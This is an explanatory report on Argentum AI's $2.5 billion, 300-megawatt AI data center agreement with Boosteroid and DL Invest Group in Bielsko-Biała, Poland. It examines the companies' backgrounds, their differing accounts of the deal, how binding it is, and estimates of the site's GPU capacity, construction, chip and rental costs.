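# Argentum AI's $2.5 billion data center deal with Boosteroid and DL Invest Group

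## What is the deal, and who are the companies behind it?

Argentum AI is a Chicago startup that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. On May 15, 2026, it announced a deal worth about $2.5 billion with Boosteroid, a cloud gaming company, and DL Invest Group, a Polish property developer, for a 300-megawatt data center in Europe. Reuters' *Argentum AI signs $2.5 billion data center deal* (2026) reported that Argentum plans to install tens of thousands of advanced chips there, eventually including Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Reuters gave the location only as "Europe", but Cloud Dosage's *Boosteroid And DL Invest Group Data Centre Plan Expands To 300MW* reported that Boosteroid has since confirmed the site is in Bielsko-Biała, a city in southern Poland.

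The contract is not public, and nearly everything known about its terms comes from the three companies, whose accounts differ somewhat. The joint announcement, *Argentum AI Signs $2.5 Billion, 300MW AI Data Center Agreement*, which Boosteroid posted on its site on May 27, describes a long-term framework under which Argentum brings in the chips. DL Invest's version, which appeared a day earlier in Property Forum's *DL Invest and Boosteroid plan €2.3 billion AI data centre platform* (2026), describes a joint venture between DL Invest and Boosteroid, with Argentum as operator and an unnamed large cloud company as the customer. The difference matters because an AI data center involves several businesses, and a company can be good at one of them without having tried the rest.

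### How an AI data center is put together

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them to draw the images in video games, which takes a huge number of small calculations at the same time. Training and running AI models takes similar arithmetic, so most AI models now run on GPUs. That is why a gaming company can plausibly be part of a deal like this one. In their announcement, the companies name Nvidia's GB300 system, part of its Blackwell generation. Data centers usually install it in racks of 72 GPUs that work together almost as one machine.

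A data center needs land and a connection to the electricity grid before it can operate. Developers state its size in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, because the electricity supply limits how many chips can run. Cooling equipment uses some of that electricity, and transformers and cables lose a little more as heat. The power that reaches the computers is called the IT load, so a site that draws 300 MW from the grid has an IT load below 300 MW. In their May announcements, the companies did not specify whether their figure was for grid power or IT load.

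The building comes next, with its cooling, backup power and network links. Densely packed GPUs give off so much heat that operators increasingly pipe liquid to the chips instead of blowing air over them. In colocation, a data center owner rents out space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own computers. Argentum has such an arrangement in the United States. Sugue (2026) reported in *Argentum AI signs USD $630 million Kyndryl data deal* that the IT services company Kyndryl will provide Argentum with 10 MW of capacity for 20 years and run the facility, while Argentum installs Nvidia systems inside.

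The chips are a separate purchase, often by a different company with different lenders. Someone must then operate them, replacing failed parts, keeping thousands of GPUs synchronized and answering to customers when the service goes down. The customer who rents the computing may be a bank, an AI startup or a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which build their own data centers but also rent extra capacity from others. Much of that extra capacity comes from neoclouds such as Argentum, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

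DL Invest is to contribute the property, power supply and construction in Bielsko-Biała. Boosteroid would contribute its years of experience running GPU servers. Argentum would deploy the GPUs and, according to DL Invest, operate them. In their joint announcement, the companies refer to "high-density colocation infrastructure", which is consistent with Argentum being a tenant with its own machines in someone else's building.

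### Argentum AI

Andrew Sobko founded Argentum in 2025 and is its chief executive, according to *Neocloud firm Argentum AI in talks for $5 billion AI chip financing* (Sriram, 2026). Its backers include the server maker Super Micro. The company signed the Polish deal about nine months after its official launch.

Sobko came to computing from trucking. His Chicago company CDL 1000 worked in drayage, the short truck journeys that take shipping containers out of ports and rail yards. In October 2022, CDL 1000 (2022) announced that it would spend $100 million on digitizing that trade, beginning with a service that found drivers for stranded containers and paid the late fees that ports charge for them. Its Batch product let shippers move between 50 and 1,000 containers at a time. Sobko has also headed BATCH Freight, which says it manages more than $30 billion of cargo a year (Inbound Logistics,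 *BATCH Freight*). DL News' *Argentum AI CEO on Building the ‘Airbnb of Compute’*, in an admiring introduction to an interview, credits Sobko with raising over $200 million from investors including Sequoia Capital and Brookfield. These sources are promotional and their totals are hard to check, but together they describe a career of raising money and matching buyers with sellers in industries where other people own the expensive equipment.

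Argentum began the same way. When it launched its product in September 2025, Argentum AI (2025) described an online marketplace for idle computers, open to anyone from large data centers to home PC owners. A customer would post a job with its hardware requirements, running time and budget, and owners of suitable machines would bid for it. A smart contract, a blockchain program that releases money when set conditions are met, would hold the customer's payment in escrow until the system had checked the finished work. Argentum advertised savings of up to 85% compared with the established cloud companies. Holders of a digital token were to vote on the marketplace's rules. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken was an early investor.

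In an interview with theCUBE on October 23, 2025, *Andrew Sobko, Argentum AI* (2025), Sobko said Argentum would take a fee of about 10% on each transaction. He said its prices were on average 40% below the competition, a smaller discount than the 85% in the launch announcement. Argentum would leave billion-dollar contracts to other companies and aim for deals of $10 million to $50 million. The Polish agreement is fifty times the top of that range. Sobko said other firms would build and operate the data centers, since "we're not experts on building data centers, operating data centers".

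In the same conversation, Sobko claimed that Argentum had secured more than 10,000 of Nvidia's latest GPUs and 150 MW of capacity on exclusive terms, and was close to signing a very large contract with a well-known company. At the time, Argentum was trying to raise $20 million to $25 million. Its public description of itself changed slowly. When it hired Nuno Pereira, who had worked at the computing companies Cudo Compute and Ori, Sobko still called the business a "compute marketplace" in the press release, which Finance Magnates carried as *Argentum AI Appoints Nuno Pereira as Managing Partner to Accelerate Global Expansion*. *Argentum AI To Transform Global AI Compute With Decentralized Marketplace*, an article that the crypto exchange MEXC republished on January 21, 2026, presents Argentum as a way to use the spare machines of data centers and Bitcoin miners.

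By late April Argentum had changed its business model. SiliconANGLE's *The third leg of AI’s infrastructure race isn’t silicon or power* (2026) reports that Argentum first signs a customer to a multi-year take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the GPUs. Argentum then borrows against that contract and the hardware, and installs the machines in a partner's data center. The article reports that its partner network has sixteen sites in eight countries, with a total of 2.4 gigawatts of power. Sobko told SiliconANGLE that every deployment begins with a signed contract and that Argentum does not speculate on supply. The earlier marketplace matched jobs with existing machines, but the new model depends on machines that someone has yet to buy and buildings that may not be finished, which exposes Argentum to delays in either.

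Argentum still relies on partners, as it did under its old model. In a July interview with theCUBE (2026), Sobko said that early dealings with Google had raised the question of what Argentum knew about running a cluster of 20,000 GPUs. Sobko responded by bringing in more than fifteen outside companies that manage such clusters and passing their service guarantees on to Argentum's customers. This is a reasonable way to gain experience, though it leaves Argentum dependent on firms it does not control. The interviewer, John Furrier, also remarked that Argentum had had no revenue the previous October. Furrier has been consistently enthusiastic about the company, and Argentum helped sponsor the conference coverage that included the interview, so the interview is better evidence of how Sobko describes the business than of how well it works.

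Argentum does not appear to have completed a data center project close to this size. The most similar project is the Kyndryl agreement, under which Argentum also puts its own GPUs in another company's building. Sugue reported in November 2026 that installation was under way. The agreement covers one-thirtieth of the capacity planned in Poland and came six months after the Polish deal.

### Boosteroid

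Boosteroid is the only one of the three with a long record of running GPUs. Ivan Shvaichenko founded the privately held company in 2016 and still leads it. It opened its service to paying customers in 2019. In March 2026, the company reported that it had its headquarters in Austin, Texas, and a staff of more than 130 (Boosteroid, 2026).

Boosteroid has its roots in Ukraine, and the Ukrainian technology press still treats it as a local company, as in dev.ua's *Ukrainian Boosteroid participates in the construction of a data center in Europe*. Boosteroid was expanding abroad when Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022. Until then, AIN.UA (2023) reported, its network engineers had flown to each new country to install and configure the equipment themselves, but the war ended that. The company moved most of its employees to western Ukraine and a few to Poland and Romania, while others stayed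 in the Kharkiv region. It postponed a launch in Latin America and put its remaining resources into opening in the United States, where its servers had just arrived.

In cloud gaming, the game runs on a server in a data center. The server streams video to the player, and the player's button presses are sent back. The player needs little more than a stable internet connection. *Within 7-10 years, about 90% of gamers in the world*, dev.ua's interview with Shvaichenko, gives the example of an office laptop that can run the most demanding titles. The delay between pressing a button and seeing the result has to be tiny, so the servers must be near the players. Boosteroid therefore has equipment in as many as 29 data centers across Europe, North America and South America.

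The 29 sites mentioned in almost every account of the deal are places where Boosteroid runs servers, and many of the buildings belong to other companies, including TierPoint in North America, Polcom in Poland and Digital Realty in Spain. Boosteroid has mostly been what the industry calls a colocation tenant. It knows how to specify GPU servers, get them delivered and keep them running around the clock, which is useful for this deal, but building a large data center from the ground up requires different skills.

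It is also unclear how far Boosteroid's gaming experience carries over to AI. The company argues that the hardware and networks for the two "share technical similarities". This is partly right, since both involve keeping large numbers of hot, power-hungry GPUs busy. Gaming is most similar to inference, the everyday running of a finished AI model, where many users send separate requests and expect quick answers. It is less similar to training a large model, which can occupy thousands of GPUs with a single task for weeks. Those GPUs exchange data constantly, and a fault in one machine can delay the rest. Boosteroid's gaming network consists of small clusters spread over three continents, and its sessions are largely independent of each other. The companies want the Polish facility to handle both training and inference.

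The deal is also large relative to Boosteroid's size. In March 2026, Boosteroid put the planned capacity of all its AI and cloud projects at more than 100 MW. Two months later, it was party to a single agreement for 300 MW. Its reported 2025 revenue was $125 million, one-twentieth of the $2.5 billion at which the partners value the deal.

### DL Invest Group

DL Invest, led by its founder and chief executive Dominik Leszczyński, builds and lets commercial property in Poland, mainly warehouses. In March 2026, DL Invest Group (2026) valued its portfolio at more than €1.2 billion, with over 400 tenants and 97% of the space let. The company acts as its own general contractor, manages its buildings after completion and tends to keep them rather than sell them. Property Forum converts the value of the Argentum agreement to €2.3 billion, nearly twice the value of DL Invest's portfolio in March.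 It is unclear how much of that sum DL Invest would handle.

Some of this experience applies directly to the project, since a warehouse developer knows how to assemble large plots, deal with permits and the grid company, and put up big, plain buildings on schedule. DL Invest already owns the Bielsko-Biała site, a former engine and gearbox plant that it bought from the carmaker Stellantis at the end of 2024, according to Baxtel's industry directory entry, *DL Invest*. But *DL Invest Group Sets Out First Location for New Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported in February that this is the company's first data center, and Leszczyński spoke then of "building competencies" in the field methodically. A warehouse tenant can tolerate a power cut of an hour or two, but the same cut could stop every job in a building full of rented GPUs, so the electrical and cooling systems have to meet a far stricter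 standard than those in DL Invest's usual projects. Boosteroid's engineers will presumably help with this, although they have much more experience using such systems than building them.

Boosteroid and DL Invest Group agreed on a joint venture in November 2025 and planned twelve data centers around Europe. Leszczyński expected the first, in Poland, to be complete by 2028 and the second to be in Poland too. He told the Polish business daily Puls Biznesu about two contracts with Boosteroid, one for the network of twelve sites and one to create a jointly owned operating company (Berłowski, 2026, *DL Invest Group buduje miliardowy biznes wokół AI*). The agreement with Argentum followed in May.

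Those contracts led DL Invest to rewrite its strategy. Berłowski reported that by the end of June the company was preparing a plan to add data centers and technology parks to its warehouse business, and was calling on the Polish state to support domestic investors in digital infrastructure. Part of the reasoning concerned the stock market. DL Invest had intended to list its shares in London, and by January 2026 it had bought 18% of Abrdn European Logistics Income, a warehouse investment trust there that was selling its properties and winding up. It planned a reverse takeover, in which a private company becomes listed by merging into a company that already is. DL Invest would have replaced the trust with a similar structure that earned its income from rents.

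DL Invest now wants data centers in its strategy before it goes back to investors, so that it can present itself as a technology company as well as a developer. It therefore has reason to want the Argentum agreement to look large and certain, whatever stage the work in Bielsko-Biała has reached. In its March announcement, it already described a site that would open with 82 MW of IT capacity and might one day pass 1 gigawatt, though it said this growth would depend on electricity supply and expansion of the local grid.

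## What exactly did the companies agree, and who is the customer?

The published accounts give the same size for the deal, about $2.5 billion, 300 MW and tens of thousands of GPUs, but differ on Argentum's role. Depending on the account, Argentum is a company putting its chips in someone else's building, the operator of the whole project, or the project's client.

Argentum gave the news first to Reuters, where Kachwala reported it on May 15. DL Invest's statement followed in late May, and the trade site EuropaProperty carried it at length. The joint announcement on Boosteroid's site quotes all three chief executives, so it is the closest thing to a text that all three companies approved. DL Invest Group's *Q1 Report* (2026), an investor presentation dated June 12, also describes the project, and Leszczyński discussed it in an interview that Berłowski published on June 30.

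| Account | What the parties agreed | Argentum's role | Customer | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kachwala, May 15 | Deal for a 300 MW data center | Deploys GPUs | Not named | Europe |
| EuropaProperty, late May | Long-term agreement with a 300 MW target | Operator | One very large "hyperscale" customer | Europe |
| Boosteroid, May 27 | Long-term framework for deployments | Deploys GPUs | Enterprises and AI companies | Europe |
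| DL Invest Group, June 12 | Project of more than 300 MW | Client | Argentum; no one else mentioned | Bielsko-Biała |
| Berłowski, June 30 | Construction of data centers | Contract partner | One very large "hyperscale" customer | Poland |

Even the meaning of the $2.5 billion is unclear. In the joint announcement, it is the value of the agreement, which would normally mean the money one party owes another over the life of the contract. In DL Invest's statement, it is the estimated value of a development program, which sounds more like a budget. A month later, DL Invest told Berłowski that the May agreement was worth the same amount. None of the companies has explained whether the figure covers rent, construction, chips or a combination.

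### The unnamed customer

DL Invest's most valuable claim is that it has capacity on order for "one of the largest hyperscale customers". A multi-year contract with a company like Microsoft or Google would make the project much more credible, because lenders would rely on that company's credit instead of a startup's.

The claim comes from the landlord's side of the deal. The statement that EuropaProperty carried quotes Leszczyński and Shvaichenko but not Sobko, although one would expect Sobko's company, Argentum, to hold the customer's contract. The joint announcement, which does quote Sobko, mentions only "global enterprise and AI-native customers", in the plural. Leszczyński repeated the claim to Berłowski in June, so it was not just a mistake in one press release. But he is the main source for it, and none of the accounts names the customer.

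The customer may be unnamed because large cloud companies often forbid their suppliers to name them, or because Argentum was using stock phrases about its customers in general. No published account links Google to the Polish deal, though Sobko's remark about early dealings with Google makes it an obvious guess.

The "hyperscale customer" could also be Argentum itself, with no cloud giant involved, though DL Invest's wording more naturally suggests a real third party. Property developers use "hyperscale" loosely for any very large data center, and DL Invest calls the Bielsko-Biała site a hyperscale campus. Its June presentation describes the project as being for Argentum and mentions no customer behind it. But the May statement gives Argentum a separate role as operator. The presentation also lists the users DL Invest hopes to attract, with separate entries for "cloud hyperscalers" and providers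 of GPU infrastructure, and Argentum clearly belongs among the GPU providers. It is unclear whether the third-party customer, if it exists, has signed a contract with Argentum or only expressed interest.

DL Invest Group had earlier announced different customers for the Bielsko-Biała site. It said banks, manufacturers and healthcare providers would be able to train open-source AI models there on their own data, in a secure environment. If one customer has now reserved 300 MW, there may be little room left for them, at least in the early years.

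### Who would pay whom

The companies have not published how the money flows, so it has to be inferred from their roles. The final customer probably pays Argentum to use GPUs under a multi-year contract, and Argentum uses that income to repay the lenders who financed the chips and to pay the joint venture for space, power and cooling. The joint venture then probably pays DL Invest for the property. DL Invest normally holds each project in a separate subsidiary, which keeps the building after completion and collects the rent, according to DL Invest Group's *Consolidated Quarterly Report for the 1st Quarter 2026* (2026).

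This chain fits the joint announcement's reference to colocation and matches the Kyndryl deal. Sugue describes Argentum as a company that finances and operates its own clusters.

DL Invest's May statement could also mean that the hyperscaler would rent the capacity directly from the joint venture and pay Argentum a fee to run the machines, which the hyperscaler might even own. Argentum would then need to borrow much less. This is hard to reconcile with the joint announcement, in which Argentum deploys the GPUs and is talking to American banks about large-scale financing. Argentum was still interested in borrowing in October, when Sriram reported that it was in talks over $5 billion for AI chips.

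The two arrangements would divide the risk differently. If Argentum is the tenant and its customer leaves, Argentum still owes rent and loan payments with no income to cover them, and the joint venture would depend on a company founded in 2025 for its rent. If the hyperscaler is the tenant, one of the world's richest companies would owe the rent, and Argentum's troubles would affect the joint venture far less.

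It is also unclear who the operator is. In May, DL Invest called Argentum the operator. In its June presentation, it wrote that the joint venture had created its own specialised operator to build, run and maintain AI data centers. Both can be true if the joint venture's company looks after the building and Argentum looks after the GPUs, which is roughly how Argentum and Kyndryl have divided the work. The companies would still have to settle who is liable when a fault in the building stops the GPUs. If a cooling pump fails and a few thousand GPUs shut down, the customer will want compensation from Argentum, and Argentum will want it from whoever runs the pumps.

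### How binding is it?

Companies use the word "deal" for different kinds of document. A letter of intent records that the parties mean to negotiate. Its clauses on secrecy or exclusivity may be binding, but either side can usually drop the main transaction without paying. A framework agreement is a binding contract that fixes general terms, such as the price formula, technical standards and liability for failures, and leaves quantities to later orders. A customer that never orders owes nothing unless the agreement includes a minimum purchase. Under a take-or-pay lease, the tenant owes rent for a stated capacity over a stated period even if it leaves the data halls empty.

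If Argentum ordered 20 MW in Bielsko-Biała and then lost its customer, it would owe rent on only those 20 MW under a framework with no minimum, but on all 300 MW under a take-or-pay lease for the full capacity. A bank will lend against the lease if the tenant is solvent, but will lend very little against a framework with no orders yet.

The joint announcement uses the word "framework", and DL Invest calls the 300 MW a "target". Argentum was still arranging its financing when it announced the deal. In DL Invest's June presentation, the label "agreement in progress - 2027" appears, unexplained, beside a figure of €2.6 billion for "real estate and data center". It could mean that the final contract is due in 2027, that work under an existing contract will continue until then, or that DL Invest expects its whole portfolio to reach €2.6 billion.

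The best evidence for a firmer commitment is DL Invest's policy. DL Invest Group's *Financial Report YE 2025* (2026) states that the company develops a facility only after a tenant has signed a pre-lease and the company has obtained senior financing, meaning loans that are repaid before other debt. The June presentation gives the minimum pre-lease as 70% of the space. Boosteroid confirmed that work in Bielsko-Biała was already under way, according to Cloud Dosage, which relays a report by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. If DL Invest kept to its policy, a tenant had signed a substantial pre-lease by then. Under Polish law, a preliminary contract obliges the parties to conclude the final one, so a pre-lease would be a much stronger commitment than a letter of intent.

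But "work" could mean different things. DL Invest was already redeveloping the old factory for other tenants, and preparing a plot for a data center is much cheaper than building one. The policy also comes from its warehouse business, where a typical project is a courier depot with a ten-year lease, and DL Invest may not apply it the same way to a joint venture many times larger. Sobko's assurance that every Argentum deployment begins with a signed customer contract also suggests a firm commitment, though a framework agreement could come before any particular deployment.

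The wording therefore fits a signed framework agreement better than a lease on all 300 MW. Under a framework, most of the binding orders would still be to come, though a tenant could already have committed to a smaller first phase.

Several missing terms would settle the question:

- **Length.** The companies call the agreement long-term. DL Invest applies the same phrase to its ordinary leases, which run from 5 to 20 years.
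- **Start date.** None of the accounts of the agreement gives a date for the first GPUs or the first rent payment. DL Invest often grants new tenants between 3 and 12 months without rent, so the two dates could be far apart.
- **Minimum payments.** Without a minimum, the 300 MW is a ceiling on what Argentum may order.
- **Guarantees.** A landlord would normally want a young company to provide a deposit, a bank guarantee or the backing of its customer.
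- **Exit terms.** The contract presumably covers what happens if the grid connection is late or the financing fails, and these are the likeliest ways for the project to go wrong.

In November, six months after the deal with Boosteroid and DL Invest Group, Argentum AI (2026) announced a $630 million collaboration with Kyndryl and published its length and initial capacity. The companies did not publish these terms for the earlier deal, which is four times as large. This may mean that they had not yet settled them.

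### The bond issuer's accounts

DL Invest owes its investors fuller disclosure than a press release. In July 2025, its main operating company, DL Invest Group PM S.A., issued €350 million of unsecured bonds due in 2030. The company publishes quarterly accounts, and its managers signed its accounts for the first quarter of 2026 on May 29, two weeks after the Reuters report.

In a note to those accounts, DL Invest stated that no other significant events that belonged in the accounts had occurred after the end of the quarter. The managers' commentary describes Bielsko-Biała as a production and warehouse complex that is "also designated for potential data center development", and does not mention Argentum. This would be strange if the company had just acquired a binding right to a large share of $2.5 billion. Property Forum put the value of the Argentum project at €2.3 billion, about twenty-nine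 times DL Invest's 2025 operating revenue of about €79 million.

The omission may have an innocent explanation. The bond issuer is a subsidiary of DL Invest Group S.A., and the parent or the joint venture may have signed the contract instead. Management may also have judged that a framework agreement creates no obligation large enough to report until orders arrive. But the site belongs to the bond issuer's group, so a binding lease on 300 MW there would be hard to call insignificant. The accounts are the strongest evidence that, in late May, the agreement did not yet commit DL Invest's property business to much.

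The land's valuation is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. DL Invest told investors in June that it still valued its data center projects as warehouse land in its accounts, and presented this as a gain yet to be recorded. Independent valuers need only revisit the properties once a year, so the old value may be out of date, but a signed lease from a strong tenant would be an obvious reason to raise it.

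DL Invest Group has also issued separate notices to investors. *Current report 6/2025* (2025), on its half-year results, cites the article of the European Union's market abuse rules that requires issuers to publish price-sensitive information promptly. The company does not appear to have issued a similar notice about Argentum. The absence is only slight evidence, because DL Invest redeemed its older bonds by the end of 2025, which may have changed its reporting duties.

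### One site or several?

Boosteroid confirmed Bielsko-Biała as the location, and DL Invest's June presentation places the entire project, at more than 300 MW, in the industrial and technology park there. Less than three weeks later, Leszczyński told Berłowski that the agreement was for building "data centers" in Poland, while the introduction to the same article refers to "the data center" for Argentum. The site covers more than 52 hectares, and the plural could mean several buildings on one campus, which would be normal for a project this size.

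There are better reasons to wonder about a second location. The joint venture always planned several fairly modest sites, the second also in Poland, as Oladimeji reported. According to WBJ's *DL Invest and Boosteroid to build network of data centers in Europe* (2025), the first sites would have 20 to 40 MW each and might grow to between 50 and 150 MW. Cloud Dosage gives an earlier figure of up to 50 MW for Bielsko-Biała. The Argentum agreement is for twice the top of the original range.

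DL Invest's June presentation leaves this partly unclear. One slide gives Bielsko-Biała 82 MW of secured capacity, "scalable beyond 200 MW", and lists five other locations where DL Invest hopes to repeat the model with more than 100 MW each. Two slides later, the Argentum project alone exceeds 300 MW, all in Bielsko-Biała. The two companies' statements about the location best support the reading that the project is a single campus. But if the campus cannot grow that far, a framework that leaves sites and quantities to later orders would let the partners place some of the 300 MW elsewhere in Poland and still say they had fulfilled the agreement.

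## What would $2.5 billion and 300 megawatts buy?

Spread over 300 MW, $2.5 billion comes to about $8.3 million per megawatt. Developers currently pay somewhat more than that for a data center building without computers, and almost five times as much for one full of GB300 systems. The comparison depends on whether 300 MW means grid power or IT load, which the companies left unclear in May.

### How many GPUs could 300 MW run?

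Supermicro (2026), the server maker that backs Argentum, lists an operating power of 132 to 140 kilowatts (kW) for its GB300 rack of 72 GPUs. HPE gives the same range for its version. Lenovo lists 135 kW for its rack, with peaks up to 155 kW under some workloads. At 140 kW per rack, each GPU accounts for a little under 2 kW, including its share of the rack's processors, memory and connections.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, adds 14% to the racks' power draw for network switches and other computers outside the racks, then multiplies the total by 1.4 to cover cooling, lighting and electrical losses at full load. Both figures are approximate, because the 14% comes from the previous generation of Nvidia racks and the 1.4 is the average of two industry estimates. By this method, a 140 kW rack needs about 160 kW of IT load and about 223 kW from the grid.

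| Meaning of "300 MW" | Power per rack | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power from the grid | 223 kW | about 1,340 | about 97,000 |
| IT load | 160 kW | about 1,880 | about 135,000 |

Racks at the bottom of Supermicro's range would raise both totals by about 6%. If the 300 MW is grid power, efficient cooling would also raise that total. In a separate cost model, Epoch AI uses a ratio of grid power to IT power of 1.14 instead of 1.4, but that is a yearly average, and a grid connection has to handle the hottest afternoon. If 300 MW is the IT load, the site would need about 420 MW from the grid at peak.

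Either way, the site would have room for far more GPUs than the companies have mentioned. Argentum told Reuters "tens of thousands". Barron's reported in June that Argentum had signed agreements to deploy about 47,000 GB300 GPUs across 300 MW, according to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond the $7.8B in deals* (2026). Those GPUs would fill 653 racks, with an IT load of about 104 MW and peak grid demand of about 146 MW. Even if every rack hit Lenovo's 155 kW peak at once, they would need only about 160 MW.

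The 47,000 GPUs would use about half of the 300 MW if that figure is the grid connection, or about a third if it is the IT load. Operators keep some power in reserve, but rarely half or more. Most likely, 300 MW is the size of the finished campus and the 47,000 GPUs are an early order, with the remaining space meant for later customers or later chips. DL Invest says the site would open with 82 MW of IT capacity, which could run about 37,000 GPUs, so "tens of thousands" would be accurate for the first phase alone.

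### What would the building and the chips cost?

Construction benchmarks normally count megawatts of IT load. The *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* by JLL, a property consultancy, puts the average worldwide cost of building a data center at $10.7 million per MW in 2025 and forecasts $11.3 million for 2026. These figures cover the building and its permanent power and cooling equipment, but not land or computers. They assume air cooling. JLL adds 10% for liquid cooling, which GB300 racks need, bringing the 2026 average to about $12.4 million per MW.

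Parts of Europe are cheaper. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, gives 2025 costs of $10.0 million per MW in Madrid and Dublin, $10.8 million in Paris and Amsterdam, and $14.2 million in Zurich. The consultancy found that liquid cooling adds 7% to 10% in the United States. If the same premium applies in Europe, a liquid-cooled building in Madrid or Dublin would cost about $10.7 million to $11 million per MW. Polish costs may be lower still, but specialist electrical and cooling equipment sells at similar prices across Europe.

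KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) lists the builder's part and the equipment the owner buys separately. The builder's part costs from $6.7 million per MW in Spain to $8.5 million in the United Kingdom, and the owner's equipment adds $3.5 million to $3.8 million. The deal's $8.3 million per MW would therefore cover the builder's part but little of the equipment. KPMG's figures are for ordinary cloud data centers and exclude substations, fiber connections and the fitting out of the computer halls, so an AI campus would cost more.

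The chips cost far more than the building. The best evidence of their price is an order by IREN, a former Bitcoin miner that now rents out GPUs. TechInformed reported from a November 2025 regulatory filing that IREN had agreed to pay Dell $5.8 billion for GPUs and related equipment. The filing also describes a contract to supply Microsoft with GB300 capacity at four data centers in Texas that have a combined IT load of about 200 MW. If the Dell order equips all four, the price is about $29 million per MW. IREN had delivered the first 50 MW by August 2026, according to The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026).

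The next table applies these prices to both meanings of 300 MW. If the figure means grid power, dividing it by Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 gives an IT load of about 214 MW.

| What the money buys | Cost per MW of IT load | Total if 300 MW is grid power | Total if 300 MW is IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-cooled building | $10.7–12.4 million | $2.3–2.7 billion | $3.2–3.7 billion |
| GB300 systems | $29 million | $6.2 billion | $8.7 billion |
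| Both | $40–41 million | $8.5–8.9 billion | $11.9–12.4 billion |

A broader estimate gives a similar total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a large AI data center, including chips, at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. At that rate, 300 MW would cost about $9 billion.

DL Invest already owns the land and acts as its own general contractor, which could lower the building cost. But in Turner & Townsend's breakdown of a liquid-cooled data center in the United States, structure and architecture make up only 9% of the construction cost, and the contractor's site costs and fees another 10%. The other 81% is electrical and mechanical systems, which DL Invest, a warehouse developer, has to buy like any other builder.

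### Two other Polish estimates

In February, Leszczyński gave figures for the same site that imply a much higher cost, about $20 million per MW. According to Data Center Dynamics, he told the Polish outlet Property News that the Bielsko-Biała data center would cost about $1 billion and have 50 MW of capacity, up from the 20 MW first planned. The $1 billion was for this site alone, not the network of twelve.

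Three months later, the companies announced six times the capacity for two and a half times the money, which lowered the cost per megawatt from $20 million to $8.3 million. Larger sites are usually cheaper per megawatt, but they are unlikely to be that much cheaper, so the two totals probably cover different things. At $20 million per megawatt, DL Invest could have paid for the building and some computers, and the February plan did include an "AI development component". In the May agreement, Argentum brings the GPUs, so DL Invest could have left them out of its total.

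Gate Cloud, a developer in western Poland, has an estimate similar to Leszczyński's from February. It plans a data center at Żelechów, in the Lubusz region, that would eventually have an IT load of 200 MW and cost more than 13 billion złoty, according to pb.pl's *Polska chce więcej niż korzystać z AI* (2026), an article Gate Cloud sponsored. Assuming about 3.6 złoty to the dollar, this is roughly $3.6 billion, or $18 million per MW.

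Gate Cloud's price is too high for an ordinary building but less than half the cost of one full of GB300 systems. The program may include energy projects or some of the computers, since its founders talk of combining power supply with digital services. At $18 million to $20 million per MW, a 300 MW site would cost $5.4 billion to $6 billion. Both Polish figures are promoters' estimates for early-stage projects, so they are weaker evidence than IREN's order, but they also suggest that $2.5 billion covers only part of Argentum's project.

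### What would the same money rent?

The $2.5 billion could also be rent. For comparison, the deal that Argentum announced with Kyndryl on November 17, 2026, is worth $630 million over 20 years for an initial 10 MW. *Kyndryl inks $630M pact with Argentum for Boulder data center* (Heltzell, 2026) places the facility in Boulder, Colorado.

Sugue reported that Argentum is the building's anchor tenant and will fill it with Nvidia B300 systems, which use the same GPU as the GB300. Argentum will rent the machines for inference to AI developers and other businesses as "bare-metal" capacity, meaning each customer gets whole machines to itself. The building meets the Tier III standard, so staff can service any part of the power or cooling equipment without shutting down the computers. The deal lets Kyndryl earn money from capacity it already had.

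The Kyndryl deal works out at $31.5 million a year, or $3.15 million per MW each year. At that rate, 300 MW would cost $945 million a year, and $2.5 billion would cover about two years and eight months. Over 20 years, the Kyndryl deal is worth $63 million per MW, more than seven times as much per MW as the Polish deal.

The Kyndryl rate is probably high for a comparison with Poland. Small deals cost more per megawatt, and this one includes operations. It may also include electricity, though the companies have not said so. Electricity would cost about $0.6 million per MW a year with the price, average workload and cooling overhead in Epoch AI's cost model for American data centers. The 10 MW is also only an initial amount, so the rate would be lower if the $630 million covers later expansion.

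European prices for large customers are lower. CBRE (2026), another property consultancy, expected customers who want 20 MW or more to pay up to €145 per kW this year in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Dublin and Paris, and up to £145 in London. If these prices are monthly, as colocation prices normally are, they come to about $2.0 million per MW a year in the four cities and $2.3 million in London, based on the dollar conversions in BeBeez's *FLAPD capacity pricing expected to rise by 12 percent this year* (2026). For small customers who need 250 to 500 kW, CBRE found prices of up to €225 per kW a month in Frankfurt, or about $3.1 million per MW a year, which is almost the same as Argentum's rate in Colorado.

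*Poland Data Center Colocation Market*, a market research report, estimates that operators in Poland earn $1.5 million to $3.5 million per MW, presumably each year. The range is wide because it covers everyone from customers with a few racks to large wholesale tenants. A tenant taking 300 MW would expect to pay a rate near the bottom of the range.

Two recent leases in Texas are closer in type to the Polish deal, since in each a company that rents out AI computing has taken a whole site for ten years. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* that an unnamed AI cloud provider will pay $1 billion for 60 MW at a site that Giga Energy will build, own and operate. Nscale is leasing 234 MW from Ionic Digital for about $2 billion, according to Davis Polk's *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale*. Nscale's lease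 is "triple net", so it also pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

| Price used | Cost per MW a year | How long $2.5 billion would rent 300 MW | What the price includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale, Texas, 234 MW | $0.85 million | 9.8 years | The site; taxes, insurance and maintenance are extra |
| Giga Energy, Texas, 60 MW | $1.67 million | 5.0 years | A site that the landlord builds and operates |
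| Four European cities, 20 MW or more | $2.0 million | 4.1 years | Space, cooling and backup power; electricity is normally extra |
| London, 20 MW or more | $2.3 million | 3.6 years | The same |
| Kyndryl, Colorado, 10 MW | $3.15 million | 2.6 years | Space and data center operations; electricity unclear |

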